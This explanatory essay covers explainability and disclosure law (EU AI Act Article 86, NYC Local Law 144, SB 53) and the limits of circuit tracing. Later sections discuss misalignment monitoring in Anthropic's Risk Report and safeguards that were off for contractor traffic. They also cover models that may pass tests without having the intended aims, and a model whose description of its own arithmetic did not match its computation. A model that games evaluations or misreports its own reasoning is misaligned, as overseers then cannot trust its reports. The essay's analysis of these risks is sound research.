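The employer might instead have pasted the CVs into a general-purpose chatbot. Slaughter and May's *Guidelines on how to comply with high risk AI finally published* reports that, under the draft guidelines, a system its provider promotes as broadly applicable counts as high-risk unless the provider clearly and consistently excludes high-risk uses. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the marketing suggests otherwise. If the provider has properly excluded hiring, an employer that still uses the chatbot for it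 may become the provider under Article 25, and would then have to write the instructions for a model it did not build.

### Scoring explanation methods against the Act

An employer or vendor also has to choose a method for finding out what influenced a score. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) rates ten popular post-hoc methods for this purpose. A lawyer on the team worked out which properties each article requires. On their reading, an explanation under Article 86 must name only the inputs that influenced the output, and all of them, stay similar for similar cases, and be short. It should also partly resist manipulation. They don't think it has to cover the model's full rationale, whereas the Research Institute wants explanations to be as complete as possible.

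The team rated each method from 1 to 5 on each property and combined the ratings. For Article 86, a method $a$ receives the score

$$S(a)=\frac{1}{3}\sum_{p=1}^{3}\frac{\sum_{s\in p}\lambda_s\,q_{a,s}}{\sum_{s\in p}\lambda_s}$$

Here $p$ is one of three groups of properties (faithfulness, robustness and brevity), $s$ is a property in that group, and $q_{a,s}$ is the method's rating divided by five. The weight $\lambda_s$ is 1 for a mandatory property and 0.5 for a partial requirement. A method scores zero if it can't explain an individual decision.

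SHAP scored 1.0 for faithfulness, 0.8 for robustness and 0.6 for brevity, for an average of 0.80. Anchors, which describes a decision with short if-then rules, came second with 0.68, followed by RuleSHAP, a rule-based relative of SHAP, with 0.67. Applying the formula to LIME's ratings gives 0.40.

The order below SHAP is fragile. The ratings for DiCE, a method that generates counterfactuals, also work out to 0.67. If its stability rating were 2 instead of 1, its score would rise to 0.71 and it would overtake Anchors. The team found that changing the legal weights by up to 0.2 did not alter the rankings, but they did not vary the ratings, which are the least certain part of the calculation.

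Sovrano and colleagues used ChatGPT to draft the ratings, then compared them with published research and changed every one. They caution that the ratings are meaningful only relative to one another and that the final scores don't prove legal compliance. They have not yet tested the framework on systems in real use.

Earlier research also gives reason to doubt SHAP's high marks. It received 4 out of 5 for resisting manipulation, although Slack and colleagues had fooled it. It received full marks for identifying the inputs that matter, but Bilodeau and colleagues' proof implies that the man with the rejected CV couldn't rely on it to learn what would have changed his score.

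The ranking includes no method designed for language models. The employer could still apply SHAP by treating each line of the CV as an input and the score as the output. But SHAP's usual problems with sampling and unrealistic inputs would remain, and the language model might also score the same CV differently each time.

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes giving readers a card that describes an explanation and its limitations. The vendor could supply such cards under Article 13, and the employer could use them to answer requests under Article 86. A card for SHAP could warn the man that a low value for "dispatch coordinator" doesn't mean a different job title would have raised his score. The warning would make a weak explanation less misleading, but it wouldn't tell him what would have changed the result.

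### How much the right adds

The European consumer organization BEUC called for Article 86 during the drafting of the Act. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) repeats the argument from the GDPR dispute that people can't challenge a decision they don't understand. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* notes that Article 86 came late in the drafting and argues for reading "explanation" broadly. On that reading, the employer's fuller letter could be a good explanation even though it doesn't explain the model's calculation.

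A more skeptical commentary from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research program, argues that Article 86 may have limited practical effect because it remains secondary to the GDPR right and covers only high-risk systems. The objection is strong where software decides alone, because the CJEU already requires companies to explain the procedure they actually applied.

The objection is weaker for hiring and public benefits, where a person usually signs the decision. Even if an Uber employee had properly investigated an account closure, the driver could use Article 86 to ask what role the software played, if the decision was based on its output. Annex III covers systems that help decide whether to end a working relationship, and the draft guidelines include platform workers, according to McCann FitzGerald.

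Weak enforcement may limit the right more than its wording does. The Research Institute points out that the Act sets no direct penalty for breaching Article 86, but a company that fails to tell people it is using a high-risk system can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. An employer therefore risks more by hiding the tool than by sending a useless explanation. The rejected applicant can still complain to a market surveillance authority, and qualified organizations can bring collective lawsuits over breaches of the Act.

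Technical standards could make the providers' duties more precise. European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the European Commission's request, and a provider that follows one is presumed to meet the requirements it covers. When the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025, it reported a lack of harmonised standards for high-risk systems. The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC had been working on one for logging, transparency and human oversight. In June 2026, EDRi and its partners still described the Act as relying on future standards, and argued that guidance and support for companies would have been a better response than delay.

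Even a finished standard would leave part of the problem unsolved, because harmonised standards for high-risk systems support the technical requirements in Articles 8 to 15, not the right to explanation in Article 86. A standard could specify what the vendor must tell the employer about a score of 61, but the employer would still have to decide what to tell the applicant, at least until a court rules on what counts as a "clear and meaningful" explanation.

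## Disclosure laws for hiring tools and frontier models

Under New York City's Local Law 144, an employer that ranks CVs with software must publish an audit of the software and tell candidates that it is used. The employer doesn't have to tell a rejected applicant why the software gave him a low score. California, New York State and the EU have since imposed disclosure duties on the developers of frontier models. An organization can fulfill all of these duties without explaining any individual decision, so their value depends on who reads the documents and what those readers can do.

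### What New York City employers must publish

The city passed Local Law 144 in 2021 and began to enforce it in July 2023. It was the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring tools. An independent auditor must test the tool every year, and the employer must post the results on its website. The auditor compares how the tool treats people of different sexes, races and ethnicities, and combinations of these. The main figure is the impact ratio:

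$$\text{impact ratio}=\frac{\text{share of the group that the tool selects}}{\text{share of the most-selected group that the tool selects}}$$

If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. A common rule of thumb in US employment law is that a ratio below 0.8 deserves investigation for possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.75 has complied with it, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

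The notice to candidates must name the qualifications and characteristics that the tool assesses. A candidate may ask for another selection process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one.

None of this would tell a rejected woman what in her CV counted against her, but the ratio could reveal a bias that no individual explanation would. Amsterdam found such a bias when it compared its welfare model's error rates for men and women.

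### How employers decide whether the law covers them

The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, applies it only to tools that substantially assist or replace an employer's judgment. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the tool's score alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. The law therefore covers an employer that gives the score 60% of the weight, but not one that uses the same software and gives the score and a phone interview equal weight. Applicants can't see these weights and have no formal way to challenge the employer's view of whether the law applies.

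Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, tested what a job seeker could find. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer.

| Employers | Number | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
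| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

The other employers did not necessarily break the law. They might not use such a tool, might have decided that theirs is exempt, or might email the notice only after someone applies, and the students never applied. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that don't. When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 said the law did not apply to them. The sample came mostly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about shops or warehouses.

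Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had removed an audit with two low ratios from its website before the students began.

Employers have a financial reason to behave this way. The fine is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, or at most $547,500 a year for one continuing violation, whereas a published ratio of 0.75 could become evidence in a much more expensive discrimination case. A law that requires such disclosures therefore needs a regulator that detects when employers fail to publish them.

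New York State's Comptroller audited the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller found the enforcement "ineffective". Among 32 companies, the city had found one case of non-compliance, while the state auditors found 17 potential cases, according to the compliance website RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The city had received only two complaints. The auditors made 12 test calls to report a problem, and operators sent only three to the right department.

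The low number of complaints is weak evidence that applicants were satisfied. The notice is supposed to tell applicants that an employer used a tool, so those who never receive it can complain only if they find out another way. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the Comptroller made 13 recommendations and that the city has promised improvements.

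### What frontier developers must disclose

The laws on frontier models use numerical thresholds, which leave developers less room to exempt themselves. California's SB 53, in effect since 1 January 2026, applies to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations and puts most of its duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a framework describing how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. It must also report serious safety incidents to the state, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains. The law also requires public transparency reports on models and protects employees who report dangers, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The public can read the framework and the transparency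 reports, but gets only anonymized, combined information about the incidents.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill. That is about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest developer in the top tier. The state can penalize a developer for failing to publish a required document, making a prohibited false statement, or not following its own framework.

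Penalizing developers for broken promises gives the framework some force but also gives them a reason to promise less. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a "frontier compliance framework" alongside its older and broader safety policy. Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, called the new framework weaker and objected that it has no binding provisions on models used only inside the company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company needs flexibility.

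New York State's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would narrow it, and she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. They bring the act closer to SB 53. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that they also give the state's financial regulator broad powers to write and enforce rules. According to Davis Polk, developers will have to file disclosures with the state, publish risk-management documents and report safety incidents. The regulator's rules could require more detail than California's law does, but it is too early to tell how the regulator will enforce the act.

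Article 53 of the EU AI Act covers general-purpose models, including many below the frontier. It divides information among three audiences:

- The European Commission's AI Office can request technical documentation about how the developer designed, trained and tested the model.
- Companies that build products on the model receive a description of its capabilities and limits.
- The public gets a summary of the training data.

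The vendor of a CV-ranking tool could use the part of this information it receives to choose a suitable model and warn employers about its limits, but not to find out why the model gave a particular CV a score of 61. The AI Office would have the same difficulty, because documentation about training doesn't remove the kind of opacity that comes from complexity.

In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that developers can sign to show how they meet these duties. It includes a standard form for the documentation. Developers of the most powerful models who sign its safety chapter must also send the AI Office a report on each model's risks and the measures against them. The Act's duties have applied to new models since August 2025, whether or not the developer signs the code, and the Commission gained the power to fine developers a year later.

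Under Article 50, providers must make sure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious, and must mark synthetic content so that software can detect it. Deployers must label deepfakes. These duties began to apply in August 2026, although the Digital Omnibus gave providers of existing systems more time to mark content. The duty to make people aware that they are dealing with AI doesn't help job applicants whose CVs are ranked by software they never interact with. They depend on the separate notice that deployers of high-risk systems will have to give.

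| Law | Who gets what | Maximum penalty | Closest it comes to explaining a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144 | Public: bias audit; candidates: notice | $1,500 per violation per day | List of what the tool assesses |
| SB 53 | Public: safety framework and model reports; state: incident reports | $1 million per violation | General information about the model |
| RAISE Act, from 2027 | Public: risk-management documents; state: filings and incident reports | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for any later one | General information about risk management |
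| AI Act, Article 53 | AI Office: technical documentation; product makers: capabilities and limits; public: training-data summary | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | General account of design and limits |
| AI Act, Article 50 | Users and audiences: notices and labels | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Notice that AI is involved |

Federal law could still displace the state rules. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal those laws, but Congress can override them. A bill that Anthropic had drafted for Congress, which leaked in 2026, would preempt significant parts of state law. Mowshowitz doubted that it was better than passing nothing. Amodei conceded that the company could have handled the draft better, but pointed out that it had supported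 SB 53 and argued for a stronger version. The bill was still a draft in late October 2026.

### Measuring what developers disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much developers tell the public. Its third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators covering the resources that go into a model, the model itself, and its use and effects. The researchers asked companies to report on their practices. Seven did, and the researchers gathered information about the other six themselves, partly with AI agents whose findings they checked by hand. Companies could then respond to their scores and improve their disclosures.

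The average score was about 41 out of 100, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta were in a middle group that averaged 36. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low ranking but gain little from a high one.

The fall since 2024 partly reflects changes in the index. The team rewrote many of the indicators and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. But some companies also became more secretive. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025, even though its overall score was among the highest. Meta's score fell by 29 points and Mistral's by 37.

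Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, how people use their models and what effects the models have. They published many test results but often too little about their methods for anyone to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests, so a reader can't tell whether a high score reflects ability or prior exposure to the questions.

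The 2025 scores came out before SB 53 took effect, so they can't show whether it works. They do give lawmakers a reason to make disclosure compulsory, since companies can withdraw voluntary disclosures at any time. The index measures how open a company is about building, testing and distributing a model, so even a company that scored 100 might be unable to explain its model's answers. The Dutch algorithm register has a similar limit because it describes systems rather than individual results.

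### What Anthropic showed METR and withheld from the public

Some developers publish reports in which they interpret test results and argue that their models are safe enough. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers the ways its models could cause a catastrophe and the evidence for and against each. The public version omits some of that evidence. METR, a US nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had access to more of it and could compare the public version with the fuller evidence.

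The first comparison concerned misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed on balance that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because Anthropic had shown that its safeguards worked. After seeing examples missing from the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful outsider who read only the public version would therefore have been too confident in the monitoring.

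That review was fairly brief and relied only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but removed nothing. Anthropic gave METR much wider access for a second project, on how much AI speeds up the company's own research, and then withheld much more from the public.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributes most of the speed-up to the use of AI in research, though with substantial uncertainty. Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR was allowed to say so and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

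These redactions matter more because the evidence was ambiguous. According to METR, much of it had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine it. Readers who can't see the withheld evidence have to trust METR's judgment on questions where another expert might disagree.

The public report also sounded more certain than the private one. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement was true of that indicator, but it hid how close the company was to its own threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D"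 section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

### Why developers withhold evidence

Anthropic told METR that it was removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. Liam Byrne, the chair of a UK parliamentary committee, wrote to the company on 27 November 2026 to ask about the redactions. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's UK and Ireland business, replied that the information was also highly commercially sensitive and that the company would not give the committee either the information or the unredacted report. She accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify, and called it a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

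The safety reason is plausible, because a detailed account of how a company doubled its pace would help its rivals do the same. Amodei has also publicly called for the industry to slow down. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and outsiders can't tell which passages it would have cut for safety alone. The cuts to another Anthropic risk report a year earlier were easier to defend. METR (2025) reviewed them and found them justified on balance.

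In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), written before the November reviews, Ajeya Cotra argues for publishing more. Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, says companies learn about one another's safety methods mainly from public documents, because legal and social barriers make it hard to share details privately. Outside scientists also need the evidence, and they have less to gain than company employees from moving fast. Publication also lets people judge the evaluators. If an evaluator publishes only its verdict, a company could hire a friendly one without anyone knowing.

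Her first argument only partly conflicts with Anthropic's reason for secrecy. Other companies need to know how well a monitoring system catches misbehavior, and they could learn this without seeing how Anthropic speeds up its research. Disclosure is harder when a document contains both kinds of information. In CK's case, a court or authority decides which trade secrets the customer may see, but METR saw Anthropic's evidence by agreement and could not overrule the redactions.

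### Disclosure that nobody affected will read

Few people refused a job or a loan will read a developer's risk report, so defenders of disclosure expect specialists to read it on everyone's behalf. Specialists sometimes do, as when a journalist found in Anthropic's August report that, from May 2025 to April 2026, filters meant to block help with biological weapons had not run on traffic from the company's contractors. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that roughly 50,000 people had this unfiltered access. Anthropic had disclosed the gap itself, but so far into a long document that most readers would have missed it.

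Expert review can also change what a company publishes. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research, and expected the company to revise the public version. New York City's regulator achieved less with a much simpler document. It could impose fines, but it seldom found employers that had failed to publish anything.

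The criticism that disclosure replaces understanding with paperwork is most convincing for hiring. Local Law 144 was meant to let job seekers make informed choices. Students who failed to find an audit clicked through an average of 19 pages, and none of the audits that Wright and colleagues collected explained enough to help someone decide whether to apply. An employer that posts such an audit may still fully comply with the law. Under Article 86 of the AI Act, a rejected applicant could at least ask about their own case.

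It is fairer to judge SB 53 and Article 53 by whether the documents give experts enough information to assess the risks than by whether they explain a rejection, which is not their purpose. Cotra thinks that companies' claims about losing control of AI are mostly too general to confirm or disprove, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions. She would rather have outside investigators produce new evidence than check companies' existing claims.

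More detailed disclosures would help with some of this, such as how often a monitoring system misses a test case. They would help less with a problem Cotra raises about testing whether models behave as intended. A model may score well because it has the aims its developers wanted, or because training taught it to do well on the tests. Both kinds of model could give the same answers, so a company could publish every question, answer and score without showing which kind it has.

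## Tracing a language model's internal computation, and what a court could do with it

Disclosure laws can make a developer publish what it knows about its model, but the developer may not know why the model gave a particular answer. In March 2025 Anthropic published a method called circuit tracing, which follows some of the steps a language model takes to get from a text to the next word. If the method worked reliably, an expert could find out what in the rejected applicant's CV led to a score of 61, and a court could check whether the employer's letter was true.

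*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

### How circuit tracing works

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers. It updates these lists in a series of layers. Most layers contain an attention part, which moves information from one token to another, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which processes the information at each token. An MLP consists of neurons, simple units that each output one number.

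Most neurons in a language model respond to many unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret individually. A likely reason is that models represent more concepts than they have neurons, so they spread each concept across many neurons. Researchers call this superposition.

A sparse autoencoder tries to undo the mixing. It is a separate network that learns to rewrite the model's internal numbers as a sum of features, only a few of which are active at a time. In a simple version, training minimizes

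$$\|x-\hat{x}\|^2+\lambda\sum_i a_i,\qquad \hat{x}=\sum_i a_i d_i$$

Here $x$ is the model's list of numbers at one token, and $\hat{x}$ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of $x$. $a_i$ is the activity of feature $i$, which is never negative, and $d_i$ is the pattern of numbers that the feature adds. The first term penalizes inaccurate reconstructions. The second penalizes the use of many features, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of that penalty.

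For circuit tracing, Anthropic's researchers trained a relative of the sparse autoencoder called a cross-layer transcoder. It takes an MLP's input and predicts the MLP's output, so it can stand in for the MLP. A feature in one layer can also contribute to the predicted outputs of later layers:

$$\hat{y}^{\ell}=\sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell}W^{\ell'\to\ell}a^{\ell'}$$

$\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the predicted MLP output at layer $\ell$, $a^{\ell'}$ lists the activities of the features at layer $\ell'$, and $W^{\ell'\to\ell}$ contains the learned weights that turn those activities into contributions to layer $\ell$. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features. Researchers named the ones they needed by reading texts in which each was active.

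Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder produces a simpler replacement model. On a smaller test model with 18 layers, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's for only 50% of the test prompts. The researchers therefore correct the replacement for each prompt they study by reusing the original model's attention patterns and adding an error term wherever the transcoder's prediction is wrong. The corrected version gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, but it may compute that output differently, and nobody can interpret the error terms.

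The next step is to draw an attribution graph. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the error terms and the candidate next tokens. Each arrow from a feature $s$ to a feature $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activity of $s$ and $w_{s\to t}$ is the strength of the connection. If a feature has an activity of 2 and a connection strength of 0.4, it contributes 0.8. Because the researchers hold the attention patterns fixed, the contributions arriving at a feature add up to its total input.

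Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of arrows. Software prunes the graph by removing nodes and arrows that have little direct or indirect influence on the output. The pruned graph typically has a tenth as many nodes and explains 20% less of the model's behavior. It often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows, so researchers group related features by hand and draw a simplified diagram.

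The diagram is only a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, researchers change the activity of some features in the original and check whether the output changes as the diagram predicts. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and the diagram contained an intermediate step for Texas. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model used the intermediate step, although the diagram also showed a direct path from Dallas to Austin.

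### Adding 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59. The graph showed two main parallel paths that together led to its answer, 95. One estimated the sum by combining "something near 36" with "something near 60" to get "near 92". The other found the last digit, using a feature that was active when one number ended in 6 and the other in 9, and that promoted answers ending in 5.

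The researchers tested this account by suppressing the features for a number ending in 6. The model then answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. But when they suppressed the features for the number ending in 9, the model answered 91, not 92 as the same logic would suggest. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into such numbers. The tests support the division into two paths better than they support any exact account of how the paths combine.

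When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, its reply described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1 and then add the tens. The graph showed no sign of this method. Lindsey and colleagues explain that a model learns to describe addition by imitating the explanations in its training data, and learns to add through a separate process. Anyone who relied on the reply would have had a clear and familiar explanation that apparently did not match the computation.

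### A quarter of the prompts

Addition is one of the successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then they found only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. An experienced researcher could often spot the key steps in a graph within ten minutes and usually understood the overall picture in one to two hours, but testing that understanding could take longer.

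The researchers' medical examples are closer to decisions about people. In one, the prompt described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, a headache and abdominal pain. The model suggested asking her about visual disturbances. The graph showed that her pregnancy, and then her blood pressure, did most to activate features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt never mentioned. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model instead suggested asking about a symptom of gallbladder disease, which the graph had shown as an alternative diagnosis.

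A doctor could check that account against the patient's record. Another graph was less useful. The model sensibly suggested asking a man with swollen ankles and shortness of breath about chest pain, but the researchers who built the method couldn't tell from the graph whether the model had compared the possible diagnoses. If a patient had sued over that advice, the researchers could not have told the court how the model produced it.

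### Sparse autoencoders and rival circuits

The day before Anthropic published its papers on circuit tracing, researchers at Google DeepMind reported disappointing results for sparse autoencoders. They wanted to detect harmful requests from a model's internal numbers, including kinds of request absent from the detector's training data. Detectors that used a small set of autoencoder features did worse on unfamiliar requests than a linear probe, which is a simple weighted sum of the model's raw internal numbers. The team made sparse autoencoders a lower priority and later moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole models toward methods that solve particular safety problems.

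The result shows that readable features can leave out information that the model has. It doesn't refute circuit tracing, because features may reveal concepts that researchers had not thought to probe for. Other tests have also found limits to interpretability methods. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez et al., 2026) cites a benchmark on which ordinary prompting and further training often controlled language models better than these methods did.

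In November 2025, OpenAI researchers described small language models that they had tried to make easier to trace by training them with most of the connections between neurons set to zero. The circuits they found were much smaller than those in ordinary models of similar ability, and people could follow some of them in full, such as the one that closes a quotation with the right kind of quotation mark. However, training such models is very inefficient, and the researchers had not shown that the approach works at the size of a frontier model.

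Academic researchers have raised the more basic problem that several circuits can fit the same behavior. A circuit is a subset of the model's parts and connections that supposedly accounts for what the model does. Maxime Méloux and colleagues showed in 2025 that the field's own criteria may not single out one explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend the field in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, arguing that networks contain explanations that researchers can extract, and that how well an explanation fits a model is a well-defined question. Their position is compatible with Méloux's finding, since two explanations may fit equally well.

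Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how this could affect a company that relies on a circuit in its paperwork. He used GPT-2 small, an early language model, and prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". He searched for the responsible circuit using thousands of combinations of settings, all from published software, including how to switch off part of the model and how to measure the effect.

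A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind a provider might put in its technical documentation under the AI Act, such as "early layers, distributed". Mahale then calculated the chance that two combinations of settings, picked at random, would disagree:

$$F=1-\sum_c\frac{n_c}{N}\times\frac{n_c-1}{N-1}$$

$N$ is the number of combinations that produced a statement, here 7,561, and $n_c$ is the number that produced statement $c$. $F$ was 73.2%. The most common statement, produced by 41% of these combinations, attributed the behavior mainly to the model's early layers, while the next most common, produced by 28%, attributed it to late layers. Half of all pairs of circuits shared at most about 4% of their connections.

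Agreeing on settings would leave much of the disagreement in place. When Mahale fixed the most influential choice, the measure of a circuit's quality, 59.4% of pairs still disagreed. He also wrote simpler statements for the person affected by a decision, but even the simplest version, with only two possible statements, differed in 39.5% of pairs.

Some of this disagreement comes from poor circuits. A third of the combinations selected only ten of 32,491 connections, and circuits of that size chose the right name only about half the time. A careful expert would reject them. The largest circuits always led to the same statement, but it was so broad that random circuits of that size led to it too. Mahale tested one small model on one task with a different method from Anthropic's, so the 73% figure can't be applied to attribution graphs of Claude. But someone relying on such a graph in court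 couldn't assume that a second expert would draw the same one.

Researchers were still working on these problems in November 2026. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists instability across random seeds among the failures of sparse autoencoders, meaning that retraining an autoencoder from a different random starting point can produce different features. It proposes a common framework for evaluating claims about mechanisms, which the field has lacked.

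### Six requirements for a legal explanation

Suppose the man whose CV scored 61 takes the employer to court. The court appoints an expert to trace the score, much as the Vienna court appointed one to work out what CK needed to know. The expert's explanation would have to meet six requirements to be useful.

The explanation must concern this decision. Circuit tracing meets that requirement well because each graph describes one prompt. But a graph explains only one output token, so if the CV tool wrote a page of assessment before giving the score, the expert might have to trace hundreds of tokens. According to *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026), tracing long written reasoning in full takes a lot of computation.

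The explanation must also be faithful to what the model computed. If the expert suppressed the features for "dispatch coordinator" and the score rose, this would be good evidence that the job title had lowered it. It would not rule out other causes, because the graph omits weak paths and contains error terms. The graph can also show what information attention moved from one part of the text to another, but not why. This matters for a long document, where the dispute might be about why the model gave weight to a two-year gap but not to the qualification on the next line.

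A judge and an applicant must be able to understand the trace of a model's computation. They could not read a graph with hundreds of nodes, but they could read an expert's summary of one. The summary would depend on the labels researchers gave the features, some of which Lindsey and colleagues call very rough. Orgad and colleagues note that even developers need something easier to understand than a finding that two layers interact.

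The man must be able to contest something in the trace. He could reply to "the model treated your last job as office work", but not to an unnamed pattern of numbers. Even a clear finding would identify a cause of his low score, which may differ from the reasons the employer gives to justify the score.

An opposing expert must be able to reproduce the result. Mahale's experiment shows why the attempt may fail even if both experts have the same model and software. With a frontier model, the opposing expert would also need the original transcoder or the means to train another, which might have different features.

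Finally, the method must not take too long. At one to two hours per graph, tracing the scores of all 280 applicants whose CVs the recruiter never opened would take 280 to 560 hours, not counting any testing. If the success rate on Anthropic's prompts also applied to CVs, only about 70 people would get a satisfying answer. The time would be much easier to justify in a single important lawsuit, although someone would first have to train a transcoder for the model. Running an altered CV through the tool 20 times would be much faster than tracing.

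| Requirement | Technical obstacle | Access obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Concerns this decision | Each graph covers one output token | Expert needs the exact prompt and model version |
| Faithful | Error terms, weak paths and unexplained attention | Expert needs the model's internals to run the tests |
| Intelligible | People must name and group features by hand | None once the expert has the graph |
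| Contestable | Some features match nothing a person could dispute | None once the expert has the graph |
| Reproducible | Results can depend on settings and on the trained features | Both experts need the model and the same tools |
| Affordable | Hours of skilled work per graph, with frequent failures | The model's maker must provide or host the access |

Orgad and colleagues point out that most interpretability methods need a model's weights (its learned parameters) and activations (the numbers it computes from a given text). The makers of most frontier models keep both private. Neither the employer nor the vendor of the CV tool would have them, because another company made the language model.

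But the law could solve this problem. A court could order the maker to let an expert work on its premises, and the CJEU has held that courts may examine trade secrets when a customer asks for an explanation. The technical problems would remain even with access. Anthropic's researchers had full access to Claude 3.5 Haiku and still learned little from most of their prompts.

### A compliance tool and the paper behind it

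Companies can already buy software marketed as a way to turn circuits into legal evidence. Glassbox, which Mahale also developed, drafts the technical documentation that Annex IV of the AI Act requires for high-risk systems. Its code page advertises a "court-ready evidence package", and the price for large organizations starts at €24,000 a year. In one published example, the software's summary rates a bank's credit-scoring system "COMPLIANT" overall.

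The product cites a paper numbered 2603.09988 as its scientific basis. The Glassbox website lists it as "Mechanistic Interpretability for EU AI Act Compliance", but its actual title is *Causally Grounded Mechanistic Interpretability for LLMs with Faithful Natural-Language Explanations* (Mahale, 2026), and it never mentions the AI Act. Mahale studied GPT-2 small on 50 sentences like the one about Mary and John.

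He identified six attention heads as most responsible for the answer "Mary". A language model then turned this result into sentences. According to one of them, GPT-2 predicts "Mary" because a head called L9H9 puts 66.5% of its attention on that name and only 7.0% on "John".

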